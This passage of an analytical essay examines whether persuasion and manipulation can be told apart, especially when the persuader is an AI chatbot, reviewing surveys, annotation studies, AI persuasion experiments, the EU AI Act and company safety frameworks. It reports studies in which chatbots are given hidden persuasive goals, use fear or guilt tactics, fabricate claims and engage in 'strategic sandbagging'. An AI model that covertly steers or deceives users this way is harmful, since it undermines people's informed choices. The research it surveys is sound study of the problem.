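### What ordinary people call manipulation

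Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone pressing them to do something they didn't want to do, such as hand over money or steal from their employer. Participants rated 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). Presenting logical reasons had the lowest average, 1.9, and threats had the highest, 6.6. Flattery averaged 3.6, and making someone feel guilty averaged 4.5.

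Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically and found that two groups fitted best, one for persuasion and one that combined manipulation with coercion. The persuasion group contained 131 of the 156 ratings for presenting evidence, and the other group contained 130 of the 160 ratings for guilt. But ten of the 40 techniques, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, did not clearly belong to either group. This looks like a shared concept with many borderline cases, although the scale made that result more likely by placing manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion.

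People tended to see techniques as more harmful if they placed them nearer coercion (a correlation of 0.42). How well a technique hid the speaker's intentions was almost unrelated to its place on the scale (−0.05), which is a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The comparison is a little unfair to that view, because the scale ends in threats, which are obvious. But participants also thought that humour and friendliness hid a speaker's intentions better than guilt or peer pressure did, and still placed them closer to persuasion.

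The harm result doesn't show whether people call a technique manipulative because it seems harmful or think it harmful because they consider it manipulative. The imagined persuader always acted out of self-interest, so the study couldn't test whether a good motive would have changed people's judgments.

Moral approval could affect those verdicts indirectly. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing how it will affect the environment. When the programme did harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when it did good. If people think manipulation has to be intentional, they may see it more readily in influence they disapprove of.

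Two larger surveys are less informative than they first appear. In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities each described an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Nearly half chose marketing, and only 3% chose politics. Political affiliation, religiosity and education didn't reliably predict how they rated the experience, and the researchers inferred that people everywhere think about such manipulation in nearly the same way. But each person rated their own example, so the survey couldn't show whether two people would agree about the same one.

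In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, people rated how manipulative the same items were on a scale from 1 to 7. Statements the researchers classed as manipulative, such as "Don't trust that economist about inflation - they were fined for reckless driving", averaged about 4.5 to 4.7. Statements they classed as fair averaged about 3.6 to 3.8. On average, people agreed with the researchers about which kind of statement was more manipulative, but they rated the two kinds only about a point apart.

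Jongepier and Klenk doubt that surveys of laypeople can establish what manipulation is, particularly if it is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. This is a good reason not to define manipulation by majority opinion, but it matters less for a line between persuasion and manipulation that voters, patients and juries are supposed to use.

### Raters with nothing at stake

Computer scientists who want to train programs to detect manipulation need people to label examples first, and they usually report how well the labels agree. The standard measure is kappa, which corrects for luck:

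κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people read 100 dialogues and each calls 50 of them manipulative. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each instead calls 90 manipulative, random choices would produce agreement on about 82, so agreeing on 80 gives a kappa slightly below zero. Fleiss's kappa is a version for more than two raters.

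*MentalManip (2024)* had 17 people of varied backgrounds judge whether film dialogues contained manipulation, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.596. *CLAIM (2025)* had raters label courtroom dialogues. On a sample of 100, kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Agreement on which of 11 techniques the manipulator used was only 0.41, on a similar measure. *SELF-PERCEPT (2025)*, which used reality television, had five raters choose among 11 techniques and "non-manipulative", and their agreement was 0.43.

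The raters agreed more than they would have by chance, but they fell well short of consensus. Allegiance can't explain their disagreement, because they had no side to take in a film. They seem to find it easier to say that something is manipulative than to say what makes it so. We would expect this if people recognise manipulation by a cluster of features, as Cohen thinks, though a skeptic could say that the raters were reacting to a general unpleasantness.

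An average like 0.6 could come from mild disagreement everywhere or from sharp disagreement about a few cases. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation (2025)*, raters had a kappa of 0.52 and also reported how confident they were. For each dialogue, the researchers calculated the share of total confidence that belonged to raters in the majority. The share was 100% for at least half the dialogues, meaning that nobody dissented, and 64% or less for the most disputed quarter. So the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of dialogues, as we would expect if people share a concept with unclear edges. Some of the unanimity may be luck, if only a few people labelled each dialogue.

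These figures may also overstate how much people agree, because raters on such projects work from a common set of labels. The published data can leave out some of the disagreement that remains. *CLAIM*, for example, tried to keep only dialogues on which most raters agreed. A program trained on such data will have learned from few of the cases people argue about.

### Three definitions and one conversation

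Research on AI manipulation depends on written definitions, and definitions from 2026 differ. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's predefined goals. An AI judge scores conversations between chatbots and simulated users for 15 strategies, each from 0 to 10, using the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its replies. Under the judge's instructions, even one extra empathetic sentence earns points if the chatbot planned it as a tactic.

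In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ask whether something is manipulation before they ask whether it is wrong, so on their account a chatbot can manipulate people for their own good. The signs of manipulation in their taxonomy, PUPPET, are hidden aims, exploitation of vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, but not all of these are required. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) present DISARM, an interface that warns people during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot. They use PUPPET's list of tactics but define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

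Suppose the father asks a chatbot about the vaccine. The table shows how each definition would probably classify three possible replies.

| The chatbot's reply | Yue and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures and a calculated compliment, under secret instructions to raise vaccination rates | Yes, weakly | Probably, but perhaps not wrong | Yes |
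| The same words, with no secret instructions or plan | No | Probably not | No |
| An open statement that it wants him to agree, then a deliberate attempt to terrify him | Yes, by the scoring rules | Probably | No |

The first two replies have identical wording, so nobody could distinguish them using only the transcript. The third counts as manipulation under some definitions but not others, because the chatbot hides nothing. Even Yue and colleagues' own criteria conflict on this reply, since their definition requires covert influence but their scoring rules for "emotional blackmail" don't.

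Their results suggest the scoring can also err in the other direction. When they told one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores fell for fabrication and emotional blackmail but rose for obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preferred conclusion behind apparent neutrality. They acknowledge that the rise may reflect cautious wording more than harmful manipulation.

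Yue and colleagues also had 14 people score 1,680 of the conversations, two per conversation. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's mostly stayed between 20 and 40. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them with the judge's, and found a correlation of 0.459. At that level, one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, though the researchers call it strong evidence of consistency. The rescaling also removed any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall, which is a large part of what skeptics and defenders argue about.

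Agreement was no better for DISARM. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 chatbot replies, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Smith and colleagues gave up on inferring tactics from the text and took the labels from the chatbot's plan for each reply. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. That is weak evidence that they shared the researchers' concept, because accepting a supplied label is much easier than arriving at it independently.

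### Facts, values and words

Justin D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, offers an explanation for some of this disagreement. He had defined manipulation as intentional influence by someone who only pretends to be cooperative. Some listeners called the definition "obviously wrong", but they had different objections and different definitions of their own. He concluded that "manipulation" covers several closely related concepts, which apply to the same ordinary cases but differ on borderline ones. For example, one concept requires intention and another doesn't, so both cover Iago, but only the second covers Joan's unwitting guilt trip.

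D'Ambrosio distinguishes this disagreement from ordinary vagueness because people disagree about which features matter, not about how much of a feature is enough. In his view, the conventions of English don't settle which features matter, so many disputes over counterexamples are not substantive. He adds that some agreement is not substantive either, since two people can both condemn manipulation but mean different things by it.

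His proposal fits both the dialogues that all the raters labelled alike and the minority they disagreed on. It would also explain the third reply in the table, where the dispute should end once everyone says whether manipulation has to be covert. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two researchers who labelled replies for DISARM worked on the same project with the same list of tactics and still disagreed often.

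Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, because raters have to guess what a speaker intended. The chatbot's instructions, for example, would settle the dispute over the first two replies. Some of it is about values. Tonya's relatives and friends could agree on the definition and on Irving's motives and still disagree about whether he guilt-tripped her over the job abroad. The partisans in the nudge experiments read the same descriptions, but their ratings varied with their opinion of the cause or the president.

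The political critic is right about how people judge their opponents, and the conceptual critic is right about a substantial minority of cases. Neither prediction fits the dialogues on which raters with nothing at stake agreed. Politics could still influence which definition people choose. D'Ambrosio thinks definitions are better or worse "given our interests", and interests differ. A company that sells chatbots would benefit from a definition that requires a conscious intention to manipulate.

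## Whether the categories apply when the persuader is an AI system

If manipulation requires a conscious intention and chatbots have none, no chatbot has ever manipulated anyone. That would be odd, because a chatbot can write nearly anything that an honest doctor or a con artist might say. Suppose the clinic replaces the father's doctor with a chatbot and instructs it to get hesitant parents to agree to the vaccine. A skeptic can argue that "persuasion" and "manipulation" are no longer useful words for what the chatbot does, because it may have no motives to examine and it can overwhelm the father with claims that look like reasons, whether or not they are true. And perhaps nobody can define manipulation precisely enough to train the chatbot to avoid it.

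### A persuader without motives

Most accounts that defend a principled line, including Noggle's, Gorin's and Klenk's, depend on what the influencer believes, wants or cares about. If the chatbot has no view about how worried the father ought to be, Noggle's test can't classify its influence. Klenk's test might classify all of its influence as manipulative, because something that can't care about reasons is careless whenever it influences anyone. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, writes that he used to argue this but is no longer sure. Machines may instead fall outside the group of things that can be manipulative.

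One answer is to examine the people behind the chatbot. The clinic wrote the chatbot's instructions, so we can ask what the clinic believed and why it wanted parents to agree. This is harder when an automatic procedure selects the tactics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained an AI model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's political opinion. At each turn a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source chatbots, this raised the average shift by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody selected the individual replies or had to consider whether they gave good reasons, although the researchers chose the procedure.

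The procedure selects replies only for their effect, so it is careless in Klenk's sense whether or not anything in the machine could care. The blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* interprets Klenk's account in terms of functions, not intentions. On this reading, a website whose design serves to hold people's attention may be manipulative even if nobody intended its effect on a particular user.

A functional test is also easier to run on a machine than on a person. Nobody can change what the doctor knows and repeat her conversation with the father, but engineers could have the clinic's chatbot recommend a useless vaccine and compare the two conversations. If the chatbot made the same appeals with the same confidence, its method would not depend on whether there were any reasons to reveal.

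### Being manipulated without a manipulator

Klenk also offers a reply that does not depend on what the machine is like. In the film *Ex Machina*, an android, Ava, pretends to love Caleb so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk argues that Caleb's situation is the same whether or not Ava has real intentions. Similarly, if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, the way Othello came to believe that his wife was unfaithful would be just as bad.

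Klenk therefore separates manipulating someone from being manipulated. On his account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. An injustice here is the violation of a right or an entitlement, and it can be quite minor. An injustice can cause behaviour without explaining it in this sense. Klenk borrows David Enoch's example of a hostage who is held in a cellar with only a piano and comes to love playing it. Her kidnapping was unjust and led to her passion, but she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without any injustice. Klenk concludes that her passion isn't manipulated.

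On this account, if parents are entitled to accurate answers from a clinic, and the father agrees because of a figure the chatbot made up, he has been manipulated even if there was no manipulator. Klenk accepts that this may leave nobody to blame, but thinks people should concentrate on their responsibility to prevent such cases.

However, the definition covers too much. Klenk applies it to city underpasses built so low that they keep some people from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the architecture manipulates those people. It would be more natural to say that the underpasses block their way. The definition also seems to make coercion a kind of manipulation, since a robbery victim hands over his wallet because of an injustice.

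Klenk's account also makes manipulation a moralized concept, since Klenk says that applying it requires a theory of justice. Most people would agree that the father is entitled to true figures, but they may disagree about whether he is entitled to hear about the child who had a seizure the day after the vaccine. The account removes the need to know what the chatbot intended, but people then have to agree on what the chatbot owed the father.

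### A flood of claims

Even a chatbot with no motives may look like a rational persuader, because it can offer so much apparent evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between 19 AI models and 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

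This may reassure anyone who fears that machines will flatter or frighten people into agreement, and it fits Costello's finding that removing the evidence removed most of the effect. The results on accuracy are less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning above 50 on a 100-point scale. But only 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

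The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. The chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

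The chatbots' advantage over the debaters apparently came from volume. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI.

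Across the groups in these experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

That is awkward for anyone who relies on listeners' vigilance to separate good arguments from bad. The students in Petty's experiment could see that one friend's career was weak evidence, but the father can't tell from a sentence on his screen whether the trial it mentions took place. Even so, he may weigh the claim sensibly, because a false claim that would support vaccination if it were true is still an apparent reason.

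Hackenburg and colleagues could not establish why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. In either case, the listener is responding to the content of the claims. But listeners may also treat the number of claims as a cue, as in Chaiken's rule about length, although Costello's AI was just as persuasive with short replies.

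A defender of the line doesn't have to settle this. Few people could assess 37 claims for themselves in the 15 minutes these conversations typically lasted, so the messages may look like rational persuasion without meeting the definition. The same would be true of a doctor who read forty statistics aloud to a patient, so this doesn't show that the definition fails when the persuader is a machine.

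### Judging the process

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had already tried to define manipulation without examining a system's internal workings. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies outputs by how they are likely to influence people, without reference to the system's goals. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

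They focused on process partly because outcomes depend so much on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. They also anticipated something like the flood of claims, writing in a note that arguing in technical language the listener can't understand "would veer into the realm of manipulation masked as rational persuasion".

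But El-Sayed and colleagues conceded that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because one conversation often contains both kinds of influence. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges the same difficulty. Labeling the parts of a mixed conversation is less difficult than labeling the whole, since the shaming and the medical evidence remain easy to tell apart.

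Akbulut and colleagues used this approach to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, whereas in rational persuasion the goals are transparent and people change their minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. By including "deliberately", they restore the element of intention that the 2024 definition left out, but none of their measurements depend on intention.

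Nine studies in the UK, the US and India covered public policy, investments and food supplements. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to a chatbot with a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

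The chatbot used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when not. Yet in the policy studies, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on what people believed or did. In the other studies, the instruction did change some results. For example, more people switched to the supplement the chatbot promoted. Individual tactics didn't reliably make the chatbot more persuasive. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the chatbot encouraged in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other people.

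The study never compared manipulation with open persuasion, so a skeptic can't use it to show that the label "manipulative" makes no practical difference. Both chatbots hid their goals, which makes both manipulative on the hidden-influence account, and the study included no chatbot that disclosed its goal. Even if manipulation worked no better than argument, there could still be something wrong with it. For example, a nurse who lies to get a patient's agreement has still lied to him, even if he would have agreed anyway.

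### Covert influence as something to train against

Many definitions of AI manipulation require the influence to be covert. Klenk (2025) argues that work on making generative AI helpful, honest and harmless has paid too little attention to a concept of manipulation that could guide design. To train a system to avoid manipulation, developers need a way to score its replies, and covertness probably does not provide one.

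Every reply has features that, like the doctor's tone, affect readers without their noticing, so developers who penalised every unnoticed effect would penalise every reply. If they penalised only the effects that human judges find objectionable, the judges' norms would set the standard, and whether an effect was covert would matter little.

Developers also can't simply tell the system to respect what the user wants. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on making AI systems serve human goals, points out that those goals are unsettled and open to manipulation. It says it is "awfully hard to pin down a principled distinction" between changing them well, as a good adviser does, and changing them badly. Suppose the father starts the conversation wanting to avoid any risk to his daughter and ends it wanting to protect her classmates too.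 We can't use his original goal to judge whether the chatbot advised or manipulated him, because that goal is what changed.

This is a strong objection to training against hidden effects, but a weaker one to training against hidden aims. Testers can ask the clinic's chatbot whether it is trying to get parents to agree, then compare its answer with its written instructions. They can also check whether its claims are true. A chatbot that passed both tests could still overwhelm the father with true statements, so these standards are incomplete, but the failure of one definition doesn't show that no better one exists.

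### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Covert persuasion may also be less powerful than people fear. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

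The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the 0.034 effect on the full scale was narrowly significant by the researchers' test.

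Much of the difference arose because the covert group saw little of the message. Four in ten people in that group never saw it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the message moved the people it reached by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

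The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of concealment alone. The open conversation was also longer and more focused, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. For a fairer comparison, a side experiment paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to present it favourably to some people and evenly to others. The favourable slant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The different topic makes this only a rough guide, but it suggests that an undeclared slant works better once people are already discussing the subject.

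A persuader who hides her influence has to wait for an opening and then keep her argument short. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. So how well an influence is hidden is a poor measure of how much it will change people's minds.

This doesn't refute the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because that view is about what manipulation is, not how well it works. People can have a different complaint about hidden influence even if it affects them less. The people in the open conversation knew what the chatbot was doing and could argue back. Still, anyone who treats concealment as the main sign of danger would overlook the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. And a chatbot that is open about its aim may still hide other things, such as the fact that a third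 of its claims are false.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot probably overstate the risk to democracy. They cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had similarly questioned whether people outside a study would put up with long, demanding political discussions.

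The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In another experiment, they gave people a £1 bonus and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by 7 pence. Months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people did with a new £1.

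Ordinary use may be riskier than the covert experiment in other respects. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The participants in the Velez study knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasion. An effect of one point could decide a close election if it reached enough voters.

How often persuasion happens also depends on the setting. Velez's chatbot could bring up basic income only after someone mentioned money or work. The clinic's chatbot can discuss the vaccine right away because the father has come to ask about it.

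## Governing persuasive AI with and without the line

Suppose a company licenses the clinic's chatbot and has it sell parents a supplement instead of recommending a vaccine. The capsules cost $40 a month and are harmless but useless. The father still gets the warm tone, the true story about one child, the more favourable wording of every figure and the long list of claims. Most people would want a law that stops the supplement chatbot but not the vaccination chatbot. Yet the two influence him in almost the same way, so a law based on the kind of influence may not distinguish them.

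### The European ban on manipulative AI

The strictest current rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the ban's wording unchanged.

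The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, list four conditions that a case must meet:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
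4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition depends on the line between persuasion and manipulation. The Commission calls that distinction "crucial" and exempts "lawful persuasion" from the ban. It describes manipulation as mostly covert, and says it often exploits psychological weaknesses and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. It says persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and serves both parties' interests.

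This definition combines several rival philosophical accounts without ranking them, so it's unclear whether it covers hidden influence that serves the listener, or open pressure that doesn't. The Commission uses consent to settle one such case, saying that a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if users know about them and freely agree. It also says practices that comply with other laws on transparency, fairness and individual rights are less likely to fall under the ban. That helps companies plan, but it makes the boundary depend partly on what legislators have already allowed, as the political critic would expect.

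The Commission addresses the problem of persuaders without motives by counting a technique as "purposefully" manipulative even if there is no human purpose behind it. Its reason is that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. The technique only has to objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

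In practice, the ban's scope depends heavily on its condition about harm. The Commission says the ban wouldn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, the ban wouldn't cover the vaccination chatbot even if it manipulated the father, as long as the vaccine does more good than harm. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The ban therefore leaves out some of what people object to in manipulation.

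The supplement chatbot might escape the ban too, because $40 a month may not be a "significant" loss for one family. The Commission's examples of financial harm do include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and a system that gets mentally disabled people to buy expensive, ineffective ones. Regulators could also point to the number of families, since the Commission counts the scale of the harm. But they would probably do better to use the EU's older consumer law, which forbids misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm. The Commission notes that under that law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision.

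### Codes and company policies

The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It lists the means as "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", so an honest campaign might count as harmful manipulation, unless "distortion" already implies a fault in people's thinking. The code leaves each company to define its own criteria for acceptable risk.

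Many companies have also written their own policies. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Its definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this threshold "exploratory".

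The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats manipulation as a form of misuse that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Misuse means that a "threat actor" exploits the model, so the clinic's chatbot would be outside the framework no matter how it persuaded parents. Google itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by considering whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one release, but if every company followed it, they could all release highly persuasive models.

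The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded models on persuasion from "low" to "critical". A model reached the critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. This rule applied whether the model used arguments or tricks, so it hardly needed a line between persuasion and manipulation.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other kinds of capability. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe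 harm. He accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models depends more directly on the line. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules apply even when no one is harmed, so a chatbot that chose the survival wording only because it sounds better would have a reason to stop even if the vaccine was right for the child. The constitution adds a condition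 about interests when it limits businesses, by prohibiting them from using Claude to manipulate users against the users' own interests.

### Designs that need no general line

A skeptic may still want to restrict persuasive AI. The table lists five ways to do so without first defining manipulation. Two have named proponents. The other three are inferences from skeptical positions, although lawmakers, courts or companies have already used something similar to each.

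| Design | What someone has to measure | Who decides | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban listed practices | Whether the practice took place | Legislators write the list, and regulators and courts apply it | Named proponents |
| Make companies pay for harm | The loss, and whether the conversation caused it | Courts | Inferred from the view that speech is a force |
| Limit persuasive effect | How far conversations move people, compared with a control group | The developer or regulator who sets the limit | Inferred from the ubiquity argument |
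| Require loyalty or disclosure | Whose interests the system's instructions, training and payments favour | Consumer or professional regulators | Named proponents |
| Limit concentrated influence | One persuader's share of an audience | Competition or media regulators | Inferred from the political argument |

### Banning one practice at a time

Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, identifying the feature that prompted a complaint of manipulation matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. People can then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. The philosopher Sophie Gibert similarly argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Legislators could follow this advice by banning objectionable features one at a time, though neither proposal is a draft law.

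Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", which is needless difficulty meant to discourage an action. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. His earlier article "Manipulation as Theft" recommended starting with bans on particular practices. The right still depends on a rough line between persuasion and manipulation, so a skeptic could accept these bans more easily than the definition.

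European lawmakers already regulate some AI without having to decide whether it is manipulative. Their July 2026 amendment bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The EU's rules on online political advertising similarly forbid using especially sensitive kinds of personal data to profile people.

A list of banned practices for chatbots might include inventing evidence, posing as a human, setting false deadlines and continuing to press someone who has said no. Inspectors could check for most of these using transcripts and company records. The vaccination chatbot would pass if its figures were accurate, but the supplement chatbot would fail if it said trials had shown that the capsules prevent colds.

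But a careful company could have the chatbot say only that thousands of parents buy the capsules and that one boy who took them had no colds all winter. Both might be true. To cover them, the list would need an entry such as "creating a misleading impression", which requires the kind of judgment the list was meant to avoid. A procedure that automatically selected the most persuasive permitted reply could find such gaps without anyone looking for them.

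Not every feature is easier to recognise than manipulation itself. People who labelled courtroom dialogues agreed less about which technique a speaker had used than about whether there was any manipulation. A list of banned features also works better for false deadlines than for appeals to fear, because banning appeals to fear would forbid the doctor's true story about the child who nearly died.

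### Making companies pay for harm

Anyone who thinks, like Gorgias, that speech affects people much as drugs do could support regulating it by its results. A company would be liable when its chatbot talked people into something that harmed them, whatever method it used. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's bans leave ordinary liability in place, including under the EU's 2024 directive on defective products.

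A father who buys the capsules for a year loses $480, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. A hundred thousand such customers together lose $48 million, so this design needs joint claims or a public authority that can sue on their behalf. The company might argue that its customers enjoyed feeling protected. A court would then have to decide whether that feeling was a benefit or part of the harm.

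The vaccination chatbot poses the opposite problem. If the vaccine protects the daughter, the father has no loss to claim for, even if the chatbot lied to him. If she is the rare child who suffers a serious complication, the chatbot contributed to a terrible harm by winning his consent. But its advice may have been right given what anyone knew at the time. Making the clinic pay whenever a child had a complication would penalize it even when the chatbot's advice was good.

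Courts can avoid this by asking what the father should have been told. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Judges can apply that standard without mentioning manipulation, but it is close to Breakey's complaint about a persuader who withholds evidence the listener would want. A court that adopted it would no longer be judging persuasion only by its results.

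Liability is least useful in politics, because if a chatbot changes someone's vote, it is hard to say what that person has lost and even harder to put a price on the loss.

### Limiting how strongly a system persuades

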